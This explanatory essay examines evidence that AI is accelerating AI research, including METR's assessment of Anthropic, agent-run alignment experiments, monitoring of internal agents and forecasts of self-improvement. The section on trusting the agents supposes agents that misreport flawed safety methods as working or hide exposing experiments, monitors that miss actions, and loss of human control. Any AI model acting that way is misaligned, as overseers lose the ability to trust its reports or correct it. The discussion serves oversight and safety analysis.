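Anthropic argues that choosing good problems matters less than people think, because large ideas such as the transformer arrive years apart and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If AI agents do that routine work, each researcher can direct much more of it. This argument is plausible for the next year or two, but less so as an explanation of how AI would get past a problem that scaling can't solve.

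### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most important evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR had access to non-public information and assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to AP (2026), METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

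*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports METR's estimate that capabilities have recently grown about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI probably caused most of the increase. If AI caused between half and all of the additional progress, Anthropic is moving about 1.3 to 2 times as fast as it would without AI's help. This is well below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported for their own work, as one would expect if some parts of research have not sped up.

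Progress across the industry had looked steady on Epoch's index. Mowshowitz explains that someone looking at a chart of only released models could conclude that the rate had barely changed, apart from a jump at Claude Mythos Preview. The acceleration becomes visible when METR adds unreleased models that Anthropic uses internally. Outsiders who track only released models may therefore learn of an acceleration months after it begins.

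Anthropic had been more cautious in September. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports the model's safety tests, it did not find a sustained twofold acceleration. Mowshowitz cites the card's estimate as a speedup of at least 1.5 times. The two assessments are compatible, since METR's range includes 1.5 and METR had newer data. Ajeya Cotra, who produced the biological-anchors forecast and now works at METR, thought Anthropic had probably crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

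The finding carries more weight because it surprised some of the people best placed to predict it. METR's team had not expected a substantial speedup, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

But outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR says much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks. That is unfortunate because public data are weakest on the disputed question of compute bottlenecks.

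Research can also move twice as fast without the acceleration sustaining itself. The threshold is 15% more research effort for each point on Epoch's index, which would double effort in about five points (1.15^5 is roughly 2). A doubling over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 is only about 4% per point. Burtsev adds that current tests measure parts of the loop, such as writing code or reproducing a paper, but not how a better AI researcher changes the productivity of the next round of development.

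The doubled pace of AI progress matters for institutions whether or not it sustains itself. If an institution takes two years to respond to a development, AI would advance in that time by as much as it used to in four years. At the ends of METR's range, it would advance by as much as it used to in 2.6 or six years.

### Leaving safety research to AI

One argument for waiting is that later AI will do safety research much better than people can now. Some evidence for this came in April 2026, when Anthropic published a project in which AI agents carried out open-ended alignment research from start to finish.

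The agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People will face a similar problem if they have to correct an AI more capable than they are. In the experiment, the strong model learns from the weak model's answers, some of which are wrong. It is expected to score at least as high as the weak model, and at most as high as it would after learning from correct answers. Researchers measure how much of the gap between those two scores a method closes.

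Suppose the weak model gets 60% of questions right and the strong one, with correct training, gets 90%. Recovering 23% of that gap brings the strong model to about 67%, and recovering 97% brings it to about 89%. Two human researchers recovered 23% in about a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 combined hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing, or $22.50 an hour. They proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with each other.

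This result is striking, but the agents worked for 800 hours, while two people working for a week put in perhaps 80. The experiment therefore can't show that an hour of the agents' time was worth more than an hour of a person's, though that may not matter to a laboratory that can buy 800 hours of competent work for $18,000.

The project's limits matter more. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, so the agents always had a measure of their progress. Their best method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. When agents can try hundreds of variations until one scores well on a particular test, a high score is weaker evidence that the method will work elsewhere. This is a serious problem in alignment research, where methods have to work on systems nobody has tested yet.

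Much alignment work has no clear score. For example, there is no agreed way to grade an argument that a model will keep behaving well once people can no longer switch it off. Suppose half of a ten-year research programme consists of experiments with a clear score, and AI does those ten times as fast. The programme would still take five and a half years, so two years of warning would be far too little.

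#### Trusting the systems that do the work

If the agents have bad goals, handing them the research could make matters worse. An agent could report that a flawed safety method works, or leave out the experiment that would expose a problem. A supervisor who can't follow the work would struggle to tell this deception from honest mistakes. *When AI builds itself* describes a future in which rare faults in today's models compound as the models build their successors, until people lose control of the AI systems.

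*AI is now building AI*, by Raj, reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. One monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, and in August it blocked about one decision in 47,000. The agents made more than a billion decisions that month, so it must have blocked at least 21,000. A low rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses actions it should block.

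A second system reviews the agents' activity afterwards, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and passes around 50 of the most serious to people. Business Today puts the share flagged at one or two in every thousand, which would imply a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. People therefore look at roughly one in every one to two million. Human oversight at this scale depends almost entirely on whether AI monitors select the transcripts that most need human review.

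Safety work also gets a small share of the compute. In one week in July, Anthropic devoted about 6% of its AI research compute to safety, and about 12% of the compute for AI-driven research. The company calls these estimates conservative and correctly points out that some safety research depends more on thought than on compute. Still, a plan to have AI solve alignment depends on people assigning AI to that work.

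OpenAI supports using automated researchers for alignment, but warns that more capable systems can be harder to monitor and that it cannot assume safety research will keep pace. It also says it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely. These warnings don't refute the case for waiting, since AI has already taken over some work that people would otherwise have done slowly, and it will take over more. But people had to turn a vague worry about supervising stronger systems into a problem with a measurable score before the agents could begin, and they need ways to check the agents' answers before they can rely on them.

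### Forecasts of automated research

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This is a company target rather than a neutral prediction, though by its own measurements OpenAI met its earlier goal of an automated research intern on time. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028.

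Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (September 2026) reports on a paper by more than 20 researchers. Some of the paper's tentative extrapolations suggest that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. The recent trend in time horizons, a doubling every four months, gives a similar date. At that pace, the 16 hours measured in March 2026 would grow to about six months of full-time work by March 2028. At the slower pace METR measured over the whole period since 2019, they would reach that length in mid-2029. Both dates assume that results on software tasks carry over to research, and the experience of Kirgis and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this.

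METR's November findings led some people to predict earlier dates. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic several months ahead of AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. He thinks a naive extrapolation would put full self-improvement less than a year away, but accepts that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. Extrapolating from a single estimate with a range of 1.3 to 3 can't support a date that precise.

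Earlier forecasters mostly expected less. In a METR pilot study in August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20% that growth in effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would become three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting world events, gave 8%. If points on Epoch's index still track effective compute as they have in the past, METR's central estimate is that this growth has already become twice as fast at Anthropic. One company's pace over one year may not last or spread to others, but 8% now looks too low.

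The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is much more cautious about AGI. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The definition is demanding, as it requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

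Part of the gap between 2028 and 2050 exists because the two dates are for differently defined milestones. An AI that can design its successor might still be worse than a good lawyer, teacher or manager. But anyone who accepts both dates has to explain why automated AI researchers would need another two decades to develop the remaining abilities. Broad abilities might depend on data nobody has collected, experiments might need more chips than companies can buy, or each improvement might be much harder to find than the last. Someone who doubts those obstacles should expect automated AI research to bring the later milestone well before 2050.
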